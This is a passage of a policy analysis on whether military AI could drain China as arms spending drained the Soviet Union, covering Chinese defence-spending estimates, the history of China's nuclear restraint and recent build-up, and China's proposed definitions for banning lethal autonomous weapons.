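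The fear that Washington is trying the same thing again has some basis. American strategists have published proposals for imposing costs on China since at least 2008. Xu and Wang see this strategy in American plans for an air and sea battle with China, in talk of a distant blockade, and in alliances that force the PLA to prepare on many fronts at once. They group AI with chips and 5G as fields where American restrictions make China pay to develop everything itself. They add that AI's contribution to military power is intangible, which gives armed forces a motive to keep investing in the hope of a leap. This is the closest they come to calling AI itself a trap, and it takes up a few sentences of a 24-page article.

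Xu and Wang also list what makes a field suitable for a trap, and military AI can be checked against the list:

- The state setting the trap already has a clear advantage. This is true of computing power, though less so of drones.
- The rival has important interests in the field, but would not go to war over them. This is plausible for AI.
- The rival has to compete for the sake of its security. Many PLA writers believe this.
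- The competition does the trap-setter no harm. This is doubtful, since American forces face the same pressure to rush.
- The rival gains little or nothing by concentrating on the field. This is false for AI, which has civilian uses that a space laser lacked.

American policy doesn't fit the theory well either. A government that wanted China to exhaust itself on AI would sell it chips and boast about its own systems. Washington has boasted, but it has also spent years trying to keep China from getting them. Export controls can both raise China's costs and slow it down, and Xu and Wang treat the two effects as parts of one plan. The simpler explanation is that American officials want to stay ahead.

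Chinese military scholars know the theory well. Tang, Li and Shen (2019), of the PLA's National Defence University, wrote in *The Competitive Strategy and Adjustment of the US Trump Administration's China Policy* that the approach used against Moscow had become an important basis for American policy towards China. They advised China to strengthen its government at home and manage the rivalry patiently. Zhang Lu (2018), of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, reviewed a biography of Marshall and credited him with helping to hasten the Soviet collapse. Zhang wanted Chinese strategists to learn Marshall's method of comparing rivals' strengths and weaknesses, but warned that Americans use it to exaggerate threats.

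Chinese writers mostly make different arguments about missile defence, where the Soviet parallel is closest. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome. *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025) lists the objections of Chinese ministries, state media and experts. They said that the system would weaken deterrence, start an arms race in space and serve American hegemony, and that it might not work. None of the listed objections is that the project is a plan to bankrupt China. Liu Chong and Xie Hao, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, expected it to make America less safe because other powers would respond.

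The Cold War lessons in this debate are also about stability, not money. *US Golden Dome threatens global security*, an essay on the Hong Kong-based site China-US Focus, argues from that history that strategic defences provoke countermeasures and more offensive weapons. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University concludes from the Soviet-American negotiations that regular dialogue and openness about new weapons are valuable.

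Few Chinese authors say that AI is a trap meant to ruin China. Most who write about AI rivalry want China to invest more. Cai, who believes economic interdependence restrains both countries, still urges China to build up its own technology to gain a lasting advantage.

### Whether China is repeating the Soviet error

Several foreign critics think that China has forgotten the lesson. Pei wrote his column after the United States agreed in 2021 to help arm Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. He conceded that China might one day match the United States' defence spending, but the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) had a combined output of $30 trillion, twice China's. If its members spent 3 percent of that on defence, they would have $900 billion, and China would have to nearly quadruple its 2020 budget of $250 billion to keep up. His 2018 Project Syndicate column, *China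 is Losing the New Cold War*, had already made a broader charge, comparing China's payments to a few poor allies with Soviet overreach.

A 2021 column that HotAir excerpted as *China has started making the same mistakes as the Soviets* argued that Beijing had abandoned its earlier policies of avoiding American hostility and a nuclear race. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, warns that China could overstretch itself if it pursued hegemony, but doubts that it is doing so.

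Checking the charge requires a figure for Chinese military spending, and estimates differ by a factor of three. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, explains why. The official 2024 budget was 1.67 trillion yuan ($232 billion), but it leaves out the paramilitary police, the coast guard, much military research and many pensions. Including these brings the total to about 2.4 trillion yuan, or $333 billion at market exchange rates.

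The larger disagreement is over prices. Many things are cheaper in China, so economists often convert yuan at a rate that reflects what they buy there. Some analysts estimated China's military spending at about $700 billion by applying such a rate too generously. One of them valued military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues got 2.7 yuan to the dollar by comparing sergeants' pay, which was about 7,300 yuan a month in China and $2,730 in the United States.

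Adjusting for local prices lowers the dollar value of China's spending on advanced equipment. According to World Bank figures for 2017, machinery that cost an American buyer one dollar cost a Chinese buyer 9.3 yuan, when the market exchange rate was 6.8 yuan to the dollar. One estimate that uses separate rates for people, operations and equipment puts Chinese military spending at $471 billion, about 36 percent of comparable American spending.

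The dollar figures are useful for comparing the two militaries. The burden on the economy depends on military spending in yuan as a share of Chinese output, which was about 135 trillion yuan in 2024. The last column of the table shows how far spending would have to rise to reach 15 percent of output, roughly the Soviet level.

| Chinese military spending, 2024 | Share of output | Increase needed to reach 15% |
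|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 1.2% | 12-fold |
| With off-budget items | 1.8% | 8-fold |
| The $700 billion claim | 3.7% | 4-fold |

The bottom row overstates the burden because it divides spending adjusted for Chinese prices by output converted at the market exchange rate. If both were adjusted for Chinese prices, the burden would be a little over 2 percent.

China is therefore a long way from the Soviet position. If military spending grew by 7 percent a year and the economy by 4, military spending on the broader measure would take about 75 years to reach 15 percent of GDP. If it grew by 20 percent a year, the kind of growth Michael Wallace found in real arms races, it would take about 15 years.

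Pei's own numbers support the same conclusion. A Chinese budget of $900 billion would have been about 6 percent of China's output in 2020. That would be a painful increase, but well under half the Soviet share and about the share the United States spent under Reagan. By Fravel and colleagues' figures, matching all comparable American spending in 2024 would have cost China about 5 percent of output, or nearly 8 percent if every additional yuan had been spent on equipment at the unfavourable rate.

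The parallel gets closer only in an extreme case. If Congress gave the Pentagon the full $1.45 trillion it has requested, and China tried to match that entirely with expensive equipment, China's burden would be around 12 percent on the same assumptions. Congress is unlikely to approve the full request, and China does not need to match the forces that the United States keeps for Europe and the Middle East.

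A country can get into difficulty well before 12 percent, though. China's economic growth is slowing, but its defence budget still rises by about 7 percent a year, including in 2026 according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. This is already straining the rule that defence spending should grow with the economy. Saunders noted that the ships and aircraft China has bought will need crews, fuel and repairs for 20 to 30 years, which leaves less money for new kinds of weapon. He also described the services lobbying for money, partly by backing patriotic action films. He still expected Party leaders to put living standards and internal security first, unless they decided that a confrontation with the United States was inevitable.

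Missile defence could test that judgement. An attacker can't know how well missile defences will work, so Beijing may find it safest to prepare for something between a bad case and the worst one, as Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests. Weapons programmes last for years and are hard to cancel, so the result would be much the same as if a rival had deliberately set a trap.

### How AI changes the sum

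Soviet military research was almost entirely a cost to the economy because its results stayed within the military sector. AI is different, since a model that plans deliveries for an army can also plan them for a supermarket. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University who often talks with officials at China's economic planning agency, thinks this is the strength of the Chinese approach. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he writes that Americans pursue general superintelligence as Daoists pursued immortality, while Chinese firms sell AI that improves mines, ports, hospitals and "even battlefields", with paying customers covering much of the cost.

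The sums involved also look manageable. If the Chinese state spent 1 percent of output every year on AI computing, and all of it counted as military, the added spending would be about 1.35 trillion yuan, four-fifths of the official defence budget. The military burden would rise from 1.8 to 2.8 percent of output, which is less than a fifth of the Soviet level. Drones strengthen the case that China can afford to compete, because cheap ones can destroy much more expensive equipment and China already makes many of the parts. In that part of the competition, the United States, rather than China, risks paying more for each step.

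Chips are the main reason competing in AI could be expensive for China. Fravel and colleagues list AI among the fields where a country that is catching up may pay more than the leaders for equal performance, because it has to fund failed programmes, training and new supply chains. China also has far less advanced computing power than the United States, so matching America with Chinese-made chips would be the most expensive way to compete. China could instead settle for smaller models and special-purpose systems, which is roughly what Di recommends. It is unclear how much performance the PLA would lose by doing so.

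In her introduction to the translation of Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS writes that China has an energy advantage, so electricity should constrain it less than the United States. She is less sure than Di about profits, and notes that China may have its own AI bubble in an economy designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits. That tolerance makes a sudden crash less likely but lets waste continue for longer. It was one of the habits that weakened Soviet industry, although Soviet factories had no foreign competitors to show them how far behind they were.

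Di's own proposal would add to China's spending. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". This resembles the Soviet Union's costly aid to its allies. Open models cost far less to give away than oil or tanks, but data centres and the power stations to run them do not.

Overall, AI looks affordable for China, more so than the aircraft carriers and missiles it is also buying. The danger most specific to military AI is that each side hands over too much control to machines to keep up with the other. Doing so costs little money, so China can't learn how to avoid this danger from the Soviet collapse.

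### The claim that America is the one at risk

Many Chinese commentators think the Soviet parallel fits the United States better than China. Van Oudenaren describes a June 2025 cartoon on the PLA's website that showed a "cash-strapped" America forcing its allies to pay for Golden Dome. The accompanying text called the project a rewarmed Star Wars. The state-run site China.com cited an American Physical Society study that found it would take 16,000 interceptors to stop ten solid-fuelled missiles, although the article also quoted a former American official who thought 273 could be enough. If the study is even roughly right, China could defeat the shield for a small fraction of its price. The same imbalance made SDI a poor way to impose costs on Moscow.

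Di predicts a financial version of the collapse. He compares the American AI boom to the internet bubble of 1999 and expects it to burst between 2026 and 2030. Part of his evidence, that most well-known AI companies showed little prospect of profit, now looks weaker. By August 2026 The Business Times was reporting that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. That revenue does not guarantee a profit, and a crash remains possible. A crash would hurt American investors more than American military power, since the data centres would still be there.

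In *From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0* (2025), Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University argue that the United States can't keep up its present policy towards China for long, because differences between its parties are growing, its allies have little interest in containment, and the gap in power between the two countries is shrinking.

Like China, the United States spends a much smaller share of its output on defence than the Soviet Union did, so the Soviet comparison fits it poorly. The Senate's defence proposal for 2027 is about a fifth of the Soviet level as a share of output. Trump has priced Golden Dome at $175 billion, which would be about 0.15 percent of output a year if the work took four years, and less than half a percent if it cost three times as much. America's weak point is its debt, since the federal government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. The country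 also has commitments on several continents, as did the declining powers that Paul Kennedy described.

*Why China could win its cold war with US* (Asia Times, 2025) says that the United States is in trouble if Chinese weapons are really far cheaper than American ones, and that China may be in trouble if they cost about the same or more. Figures from Fravel and colleagues suggest that the cost difference varies by weapon, with China at an advantage in weapons that take a lot of labour and at a disadvantage in those that need the most advanced chips and engines.

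Xi's advisers told Wei that Xi is aiming for what Mao called a strategic stalemate, a long balance in which American pressure becomes bearable and China gains time to catch up. *The China–US Strategic Stalemate in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026), by the CASS scholars Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping, describes the rivalry as already entering a comprehensive and long-term stalemate. Such a strategy requires China to conserve resources, which is a reason not to match every American programme. It is a weaker reason to sign agreements, because a government that expects its rival to tire first may prefer to wait for better terms.

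## What restraint has meant in China's nuclear strategy

China has spent decades choosing not to match its rivals' nuclear arsenals. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, and twenty years later the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times larger than its own. China's record of restraint is longer with nuclear weapons than with any other weapon, so it is the best guide to how far a Chinese promise of restraint can be trusted.

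A government can show nuclear restraint by building fewer weapons than it could, by not keeping its weapons ready to fire, or by setting rules for when it will use them. It can do one of these without the others. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first, when it had tens of thousands of them. Governments can also abandon some kinds of restraint faster than others. Building a large arsenal takes years, and satellites can usually detect it. Moving warheads from storage to missiles takes hours or days, and leaders can break a promise about use in minutes.

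### The pledge of 1964

On the day of its first nuclear test, China declared in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would never "at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. It said that American threats had forced it to build the bomb and that it wanted to break the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It dismissed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as "a big fraud" and proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would promise, as a first step, not to use their weapons.

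China gave up very little by making the pledge at the time. It had no missile that could reach America, and a nuclear attack on either superpower would have been suicidal. The summit proposal would have required Washington to give up much more, because America planned to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks overran Western Europe. China has repeated the pledge for 62 years, most recently in a white paper of late 2025, which makes it hard to dismiss as propaganda. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2022) that no other nuclear power has made an unconditional no-first-use pledge. India, which comes closest, reserves the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons.

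There are doubts about how firm China's no-first-use pledge is. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a Federation of American Scientists estimate, that Chinese officials have privately claimed the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider striking first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival. Nobody can test either claim without a war, so outsiders can only ask whether China's forces look consistent with the pledge.

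China's early missiles were nearly useless for a surprise attack because crews had to roll them out of caves, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel. China still stores most of its warheads separate from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues (2026) estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 are on missiles. Storage may reflect more than caution about war. Xi has purged so many senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, that Kristensen and colleagues think he is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

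China also stopped testing nuclear weapons. It announced a moratorium in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) on the day of its last test. By then it had conducted 45 tests, less than 3 percent of the American and Soviet total. The moratorium limits what China can build, because a very different warhead would probably need new tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. The organization that monitors the global test ban had recorded two small tremors near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged explosion but could not determine their cause, and Norwegian seismologists did not rule out an earthquake.

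### Assured retaliation

In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), the American scholars Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros call China's strategy assured retaliation, which means trying to deter nuclear attack with a small number of weapons that could survive one and do unacceptable damage in return. Many other scholars call it minimum deterrence, which means threatening the least damage that will prevent an attack, with the fewest possible weapons. Some have seen signs of limited deterrence, which requires enough weapons of different kinds to fight a nuclear war at every level, from a single small strike upwards. Fravel and Medeiros prefer their own term because Chinese leaders talked mainly about being able to strike back.

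Chinese leaders didn't think it took many weapons to deter a nuclear attack. Mao reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six atomic bombs. In 1983 Deng Xiaoping told Canada's prime minister that anyone who tried to destroy China would suffer "some retaliation". China couldn't have promised much more. In 1985 it may have had 151 warheads, roughly half as many as Britain or France. In the early 1990s it reportedly had four missiles that could reach Washington, and its only missile submarine had never gone on a deterrent patrol. Retaliation was far from assured, but an American president could not have been certain of destroying every missile, and Chinese leaders seem to have thought that this doubt was enough to prevent an attack.

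A strategy of assured retaliation doesn't determine the size of the arsenal. Suppose a government wants ten warheads to reach their targets after a first strike. It needs 20 if the attacker can destroy half its force and has no missile defences, and 200 if the attacker can destroy 90 percent and shoot down half of the rest. If those figures rise to 95 percent and three-quarters, it needs 800, although its strategy hasn't changed. In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack, but three years later he said, "We will have more if they have more."

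### Why the arsenal stayed small

Poverty is a good explanation for China's small nuclear arsenal in the 1960s and 1970s, but a weaker one for later decades. China had enough fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that warheads need, for a much larger arsenal than it built. Its military budget rose quickly from 1989, yet by the late 1990s it had only about twenty intercontinental missiles. Jiang Zemin, who led China through the 1990s, chose to spend the money on conventional forces.

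Technical limits held back China's missiles more than its warheads. China didn't have a missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s, and its submarine programme had repeated problems. But it had developed a neutron bomb by the 1980s, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that wants stronger US nuclear forces. Technical problems explain why China had few long-range missiles in 1975, but not why it still had so few twenty years later.

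Domestic politics also played a part. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party, the PLA's main research academy lost 70 percent of its authorized staff. The missile force, then called the Second Artillery, got its first strategy research office in 1978. It published its first real study of how to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, twenty years after China acquired them. Meanwhile, scientists decided what to build, within limits that Mao and Deng had set and nobody dared to question. Unlike the US Air Force during the missile gap debate, China's missile officers had almost no say in how many weapons their country needed.

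Fravel and Medeiros explain China's restraint mainly by the beliefs of Mao and Deng, and point out that the strategy changed little once money and expertise became available in the 1980s. Their account is weaker for relying on what the leaders said, because leaders who can't afford a big arsenal have good reason to say they don't want one. Still, China stayed restrained for about a quarter of a century after it could have built much more, and neither a lack of money nor a lack of technology explains that well. If the restraint came from the leaders' beliefs, a leader with different beliefs could end it quickly.

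### Leverage without nuclear threats

Weapons that exist only to answer a nuclear attack are little help in a conventional war over Taiwan. A nuclear power fighting another wants to frighten its enemy into giving way without starting a nuclear war. Some states threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as NATO did in the Cold War. Others try to build conventional forces that would win outright. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that China instead adopted what she calls strategic substitution. China threatens to escalate with precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites, and leaves the enemy to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

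*CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* describes how China came to seek leverage over the United States without threatening nuclear first use. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the Kosovo war, Jiang Zemin told the PLA to look urgently for more leverage. Zhu Guangya, a senior nuclear scientist, doubted that threatening first use would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. General Zhang Wannian warned that China's conventional forces were weak and money was short. China turned to missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons because they were quicker to build than a superior navy and air force, and threats to use them were more credible than nuclear threats.

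If Cunningham is right, China's nuclear restraint depended on having other ways to threaten its adversaries. Zhu objected to nuclear threats because he thought they wouldn't work, not because he thought them immoral. These alternatives have since lost some of their value. By about 2010 Chinese leaders had realized that their own networks were vulnerable too. Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine have had disappointing results, and the United States is replacing a few elaborate satellites with many cheaper ones, which are harder to knock out. No serious crisis has tested whether China's approach works.

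Cunningham has three criteria for a weapon that can substitute for nuclear threats:

- It can do large-scale damage that is hard to defend against.
- Using it crosses a line that both sides recognize in a limited war.
- It shares technology with nuclear forces, so using it could set off a nuclear war by accident.

In Cunningham's view, AI doesn't meet these criteria because it is a general-purpose technology. Still, if AI gave the PLA a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, China might decide that it could win without the substitutes or nuclear threats. Armed drones are closer to meeting the criteria. In June 2025 Ukraine used dozens of small, cheap ones to attack Russia's nuclear bombers at their bases. Cunningham thinks the PLA has so far treated drones mainly as weapons for fighting, and that China would probably need another shock like Belgrade before it used them for coercion.

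Cunningham's theory implies that limits on military AI could weaken China's nuclear restraint. China could be restrained about nuclear weapons partly because it was unrestrained about missiles and cyber weapons. If it accepted strict limits on AI, it might look for leverage elsewhere, and nuclear weapons are a more realistic option for China now than they were in 1999. Cunningham doesn't make this argument herself, and it would apply only to limits that deprived China of real military advantages.

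### The build-up since 2020

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is adding another 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. When foreign researchers found the fields in satellite images, Chinese state media said they were windmills. In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues estimated that China had about 620 warheads, compared with the Pentagon's estimate in the "low-200s" for 2020.

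That estimate is less independent than it looks. The Pentagon says China has just over 600 warheads and has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading. They can reach the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos. They also warn that estimates of China's forces tend to build on one another, sometimes without readers noticing, and their own may partly do the same.

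The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, a projection that appears to extend the growth of 2019 to 2023. Growth has since slowed. China had been adding about 100 warheads a year, but the Pentagon's December 2025 report found that the total had stayed in the low 600s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). To get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 a year. Kristensen and colleagues estimated 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, published in March of that year, and their later estimate of 620 implies growth of about 15 a year.

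Production could speed up again. China's existing fissile material is probably enough for about 1,000 warheads, and two new reactors, which it says are civilian, could make plutonium for more. Forecasts of the arsenal's size have often been wrong, some too high and some too low. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, saw that better American weapons might push China to expand its force, but *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, predicted that the growth would be modest.

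| Forecast | Forecaster and year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 800 warheads by 1994 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | Still in the low 200s in 2020 |
| More than 460 by 2020 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | Low 200s |
| Modest expansion | Cunningham and Fravel, 2015 | Roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025 |
| 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 | Pentagon, 2021 | About 620 in total in July 2026 |
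| About 1,500 by 2035 | Pentagon, 2022 | The Pentagon has not repeated it since 2023 |

Breaking Defense (2025) reported totals of 5,177 warheads for the United States and 5,459 for Russia. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than a third of either total, so American officials who call China a future nuclear equal are exaggerating, at least about numbers.

Restraint in deployment is weakening too, though the evidence is thinner. The Pentagon believes that China wants to be able to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. China has probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit, and missiles in silos can be fired quickly. In a 2021 exercise, the instructors told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. Standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander fired his missiles on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues don't regard any of this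 as proof of a new policy. But under launch on warning, a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its 1964 no-first-use pledge.

### Fear, status and politics

Many American and Chinese experts think the build-up is meant to protect China's second strike. American missiles have become more accurate and American missile defences have improved, and some Chinese researchers now worry that AI could help find China's launchers. According to Hiim, Fravel and Trøan in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Chinese strategists also worry that, as the conventional balance in Asia shifts and the United States develops smaller nuclear weapons, Washington might use a few of them in a war it was losing.

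Zhao argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that such military fears are not the main cause. He gives four reasons:

1. American improvements have been gradual, and China did not expand its arsenal significantly after Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983 or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.
2. Hundreds of silos are an expensive answer to missile defence. Russia, which has the same worry, developed new kinds of missile that could get around the defences.
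3. Many Chinese nuclear experts, including military ones, did not expect the build-up. In private conversations, many still say that they don't understand its military purpose.
4. If American weapons had been the reason, Beijing could have said so and put the blame on Washington. Instead it said nothing, and then denied that a large expansion was happening.

The first of these is weaker than it seems. Gradual improvements can suddenly change what a small force needs, as the jump from 200 warheads to 800 in the earlier example showed. Zhao also concedes that silos may help against a disarming first strike, since an attacker has to aim at all of them. The Chinese experts' surprise is much harder to dismiss, because they should have noticed if the threat to the second strike had become urgent.

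Status alone can't explain the change. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's standing as a great power, but Mao, Deng and their successors had all said something similar while keeping the arsenal small.

Zhao's own explanation is that Xi expects the United States to resist China's rise and believes that a bigger arsenal will make it give up sooner. The official term for this is "strategic counterbalance". In December 2012, weeks after taking over the Party, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used about it. Three years later he made it a full service, the Rocket Force. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he ordered the PLA to "accelerate" its strategic deterrent. A professor at the Rocket Force's college reported that Xi also praised Russia in 2012 for putting nuclear weapons first even when its economy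 was in decline. This praise is hard to reconcile with the belief that the main lesson China's leaders took from the Soviet collapse was not to overspend on arms.

The timing fits Zhao's account well, since Xi's instructions came before the silos and Trump's Golden Dome missile shield came after them. Cunningham also thinks the build-up sped up mainly because of a change in who influences nuclear strategy inside China, and has found little sign that China is moving towards first use. But Zhao's fourth reason also counts against his own theory, since a government that builds weapons to impress a rival has little reason to call them windmills. Zhao answers that Beijing was buying time and knew that American satellites would see the silos anyway, which is possible but convenient for his theory. Most likely, Xi made a political decision to have a much larger force, and fear of a first strike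 shaped the form it took.

### Principle or convenience

China's government says it has not abandoned restraint. Its 2025 white paper still claimed that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires and stays out of arms races. The government has never said what that minimum is, so no warhead count could show that it had broken this commitment. Deng's remark of 1981 suggests that restraint in building was always conditional. It lasted for more than fifty years and continued after China escaped the poverty that might have explained it. But it depended on the views of a few leaders, not on an agreement with another country. When Xi changed course, the experts who believed in the old policy had no way to object, and many didn't know it had changed.

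The case that China acted on principle is stronger for its no-first-use pledge. China kept the pledge after 1999, when it urgently wanted leverage and nuclear threats might have been the cheapest way to get it, and spent years and a great deal of money on alternatives. But its officials rejected nuclear threats as unconvincing, and a larger and more varied arsenal could make them more convincing. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China was probably seeking warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. China could use such weapons to answer a limited American nuclear strike in kind or to carry out a limited strike first.

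## The Chinese arguments for restraint in military AI

Like its nuclear pledge, China's official proposals on military AI would limit how states use certain weapons but leave them largely free to build those weapons. Chinese scholars argue for restraint on broader grounds. They fear that military AI could start a war by accident, expose China's nuclear missiles, fail in battle, or draw China and the United States into a race that makes neither safer. Each of these arguments faces a serious objection, and some of the best come from Chinese authors who want the PLA to adopt AI faster.

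### The official position since 2018

In April 2018, at the UN talks in Geneva, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegates stressed that the ban was "limited to use only", according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), so states could have kept developing and stockpiling the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The position paper China had released a few days earlier didn't support a ban, as Lawfare pointed out, but China repeated the paper's definition of autonomous weapons in 2022.

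In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented what he called the country's first proposal for regulating military AI (Xinhua, 2021). In this proposal, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the foreign ministry asked all countries to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and avoid the premature use of technology that could do serious harm. These requests concern how countries use and deploy weapons. The ministry also asked for "self-restraint" in AI research, but it named nothing that countries should stop developing and assumed that they would continue "developing advanced weapon systems".

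The ministry also asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". Only a country that is already ahead can hope for such an advantage, so China gave up little by asking, and the request was obviously aimed at the United States.

The Global AI Governance Initiative covers AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the foreign ministry's list of its AI texts, dates it to 20 October 2023. On weapons, the Chinese government mainly repeated its call for major powers to be prudent and responsible. At the UN in October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs offered three sets of principles for military AI: prudence and agile governance, a "human-centered" approach and "AI for Good", and multilateral cooperation. None of these principles specifies a weapon that China would give up.

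The government gave its latest full account in November 2025, in the arms control white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It wrote that people must bear the ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. It also promised that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence says that China "advances its military intelligence", which here almost certainly means intelligentization, not spying. The government's reasons were global military trends, national security and the needs of defence. Keeping up with global trends means building partly because other armies build. An arms race is defined by that motive and by the speed of the buildup, for which the government gave no figures.

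In its November 2025 working paper for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, China also called that treaty "the most appropriate forum" for negotiating on autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States can each block a rule. That may be why China likes the forum, but there is also a good argument for it, since a treaty would not restrain the strongest military powers if they refused to join.

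The defence ministry has used much more dramatic language. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that uncontrolled military use of AI could one day make the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator* real, according to NEWS.ru. He objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies, and to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. American media had earlier reported that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted military use of Anthropic's AI. Jiang criticised American conduct and called for UN rules but, in NEWS.ru's account, announced no new limit on the PLA.

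Commentators sometimes make the official position sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a researcher at China's Qiyuan Laboratory wrote in Global Times that the 2021 paper had set out the principle of "meaningful human control". The paper doesn't use that phrase, which campaigners against autonomous weapons generally use to mean that a person understands and decides on an attack. The ministry asked for human control in general and the ability to suspend a weapon.

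### Which weapons the ban would cover

China set out its definition most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It wants states to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

1. It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or controls it during the entire process of carrying out its task.
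3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

China proposes a ban on weapons that have all five features. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, points out that a weapon lacking any one of them would escape the ban. The table applies the test to real and imaginary weapons.

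| Weapon | Can kill | No human control | Can't be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy drone, which hunts radars | Yes | Yes, after launch | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Drone that steers itself to a pilot's chosen target after losing its signal | Yes | No | Yes, by then | No | No | No |
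| Imaginary swarm that attacks anyone in an area and teaches itself new tactics, but obeys a recall signal | Yes | Yes, until recalled | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same swarm without the recall signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The landmine falls outside China's proposed ban only because it can't learn. China would probably call it automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it wants the Geneva experts to draw, and other rules already restrict mines. But the example shows how many weapons the ban leaves out by requiring the fifth feature, the ability to learn. The ban wouldn't cover the imaginary swarm either, because the swarm can be recalled, although the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Only the last weapon would be banned, and no general would want it because it would attack his own soldiers too.

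The second feature may be an even bigger loophole. If pressing the launch button counts as part of the task, every weapon that a person launches has had human intervention. China also limits the discussion to weapons that carry a lethal payload, which excludes reconnaissance drones, however autonomous, and software such as Israel's Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike.

China's rules for acceptable weapons are stricter, requiring that they always be under human control and that people be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would exclude a drone that has lost its signal, and perhaps the Harpy. Such weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China doesn't explain what states should do about them. It lets each country choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so nobody outside the PLA would check how China applied the rules.

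China's model for the ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits their use and transfer but not their development. The protocol required China to give something up, since a Chinese state company was marketing such a laser in 1995, whereas a ban on weapons with all five features would not.

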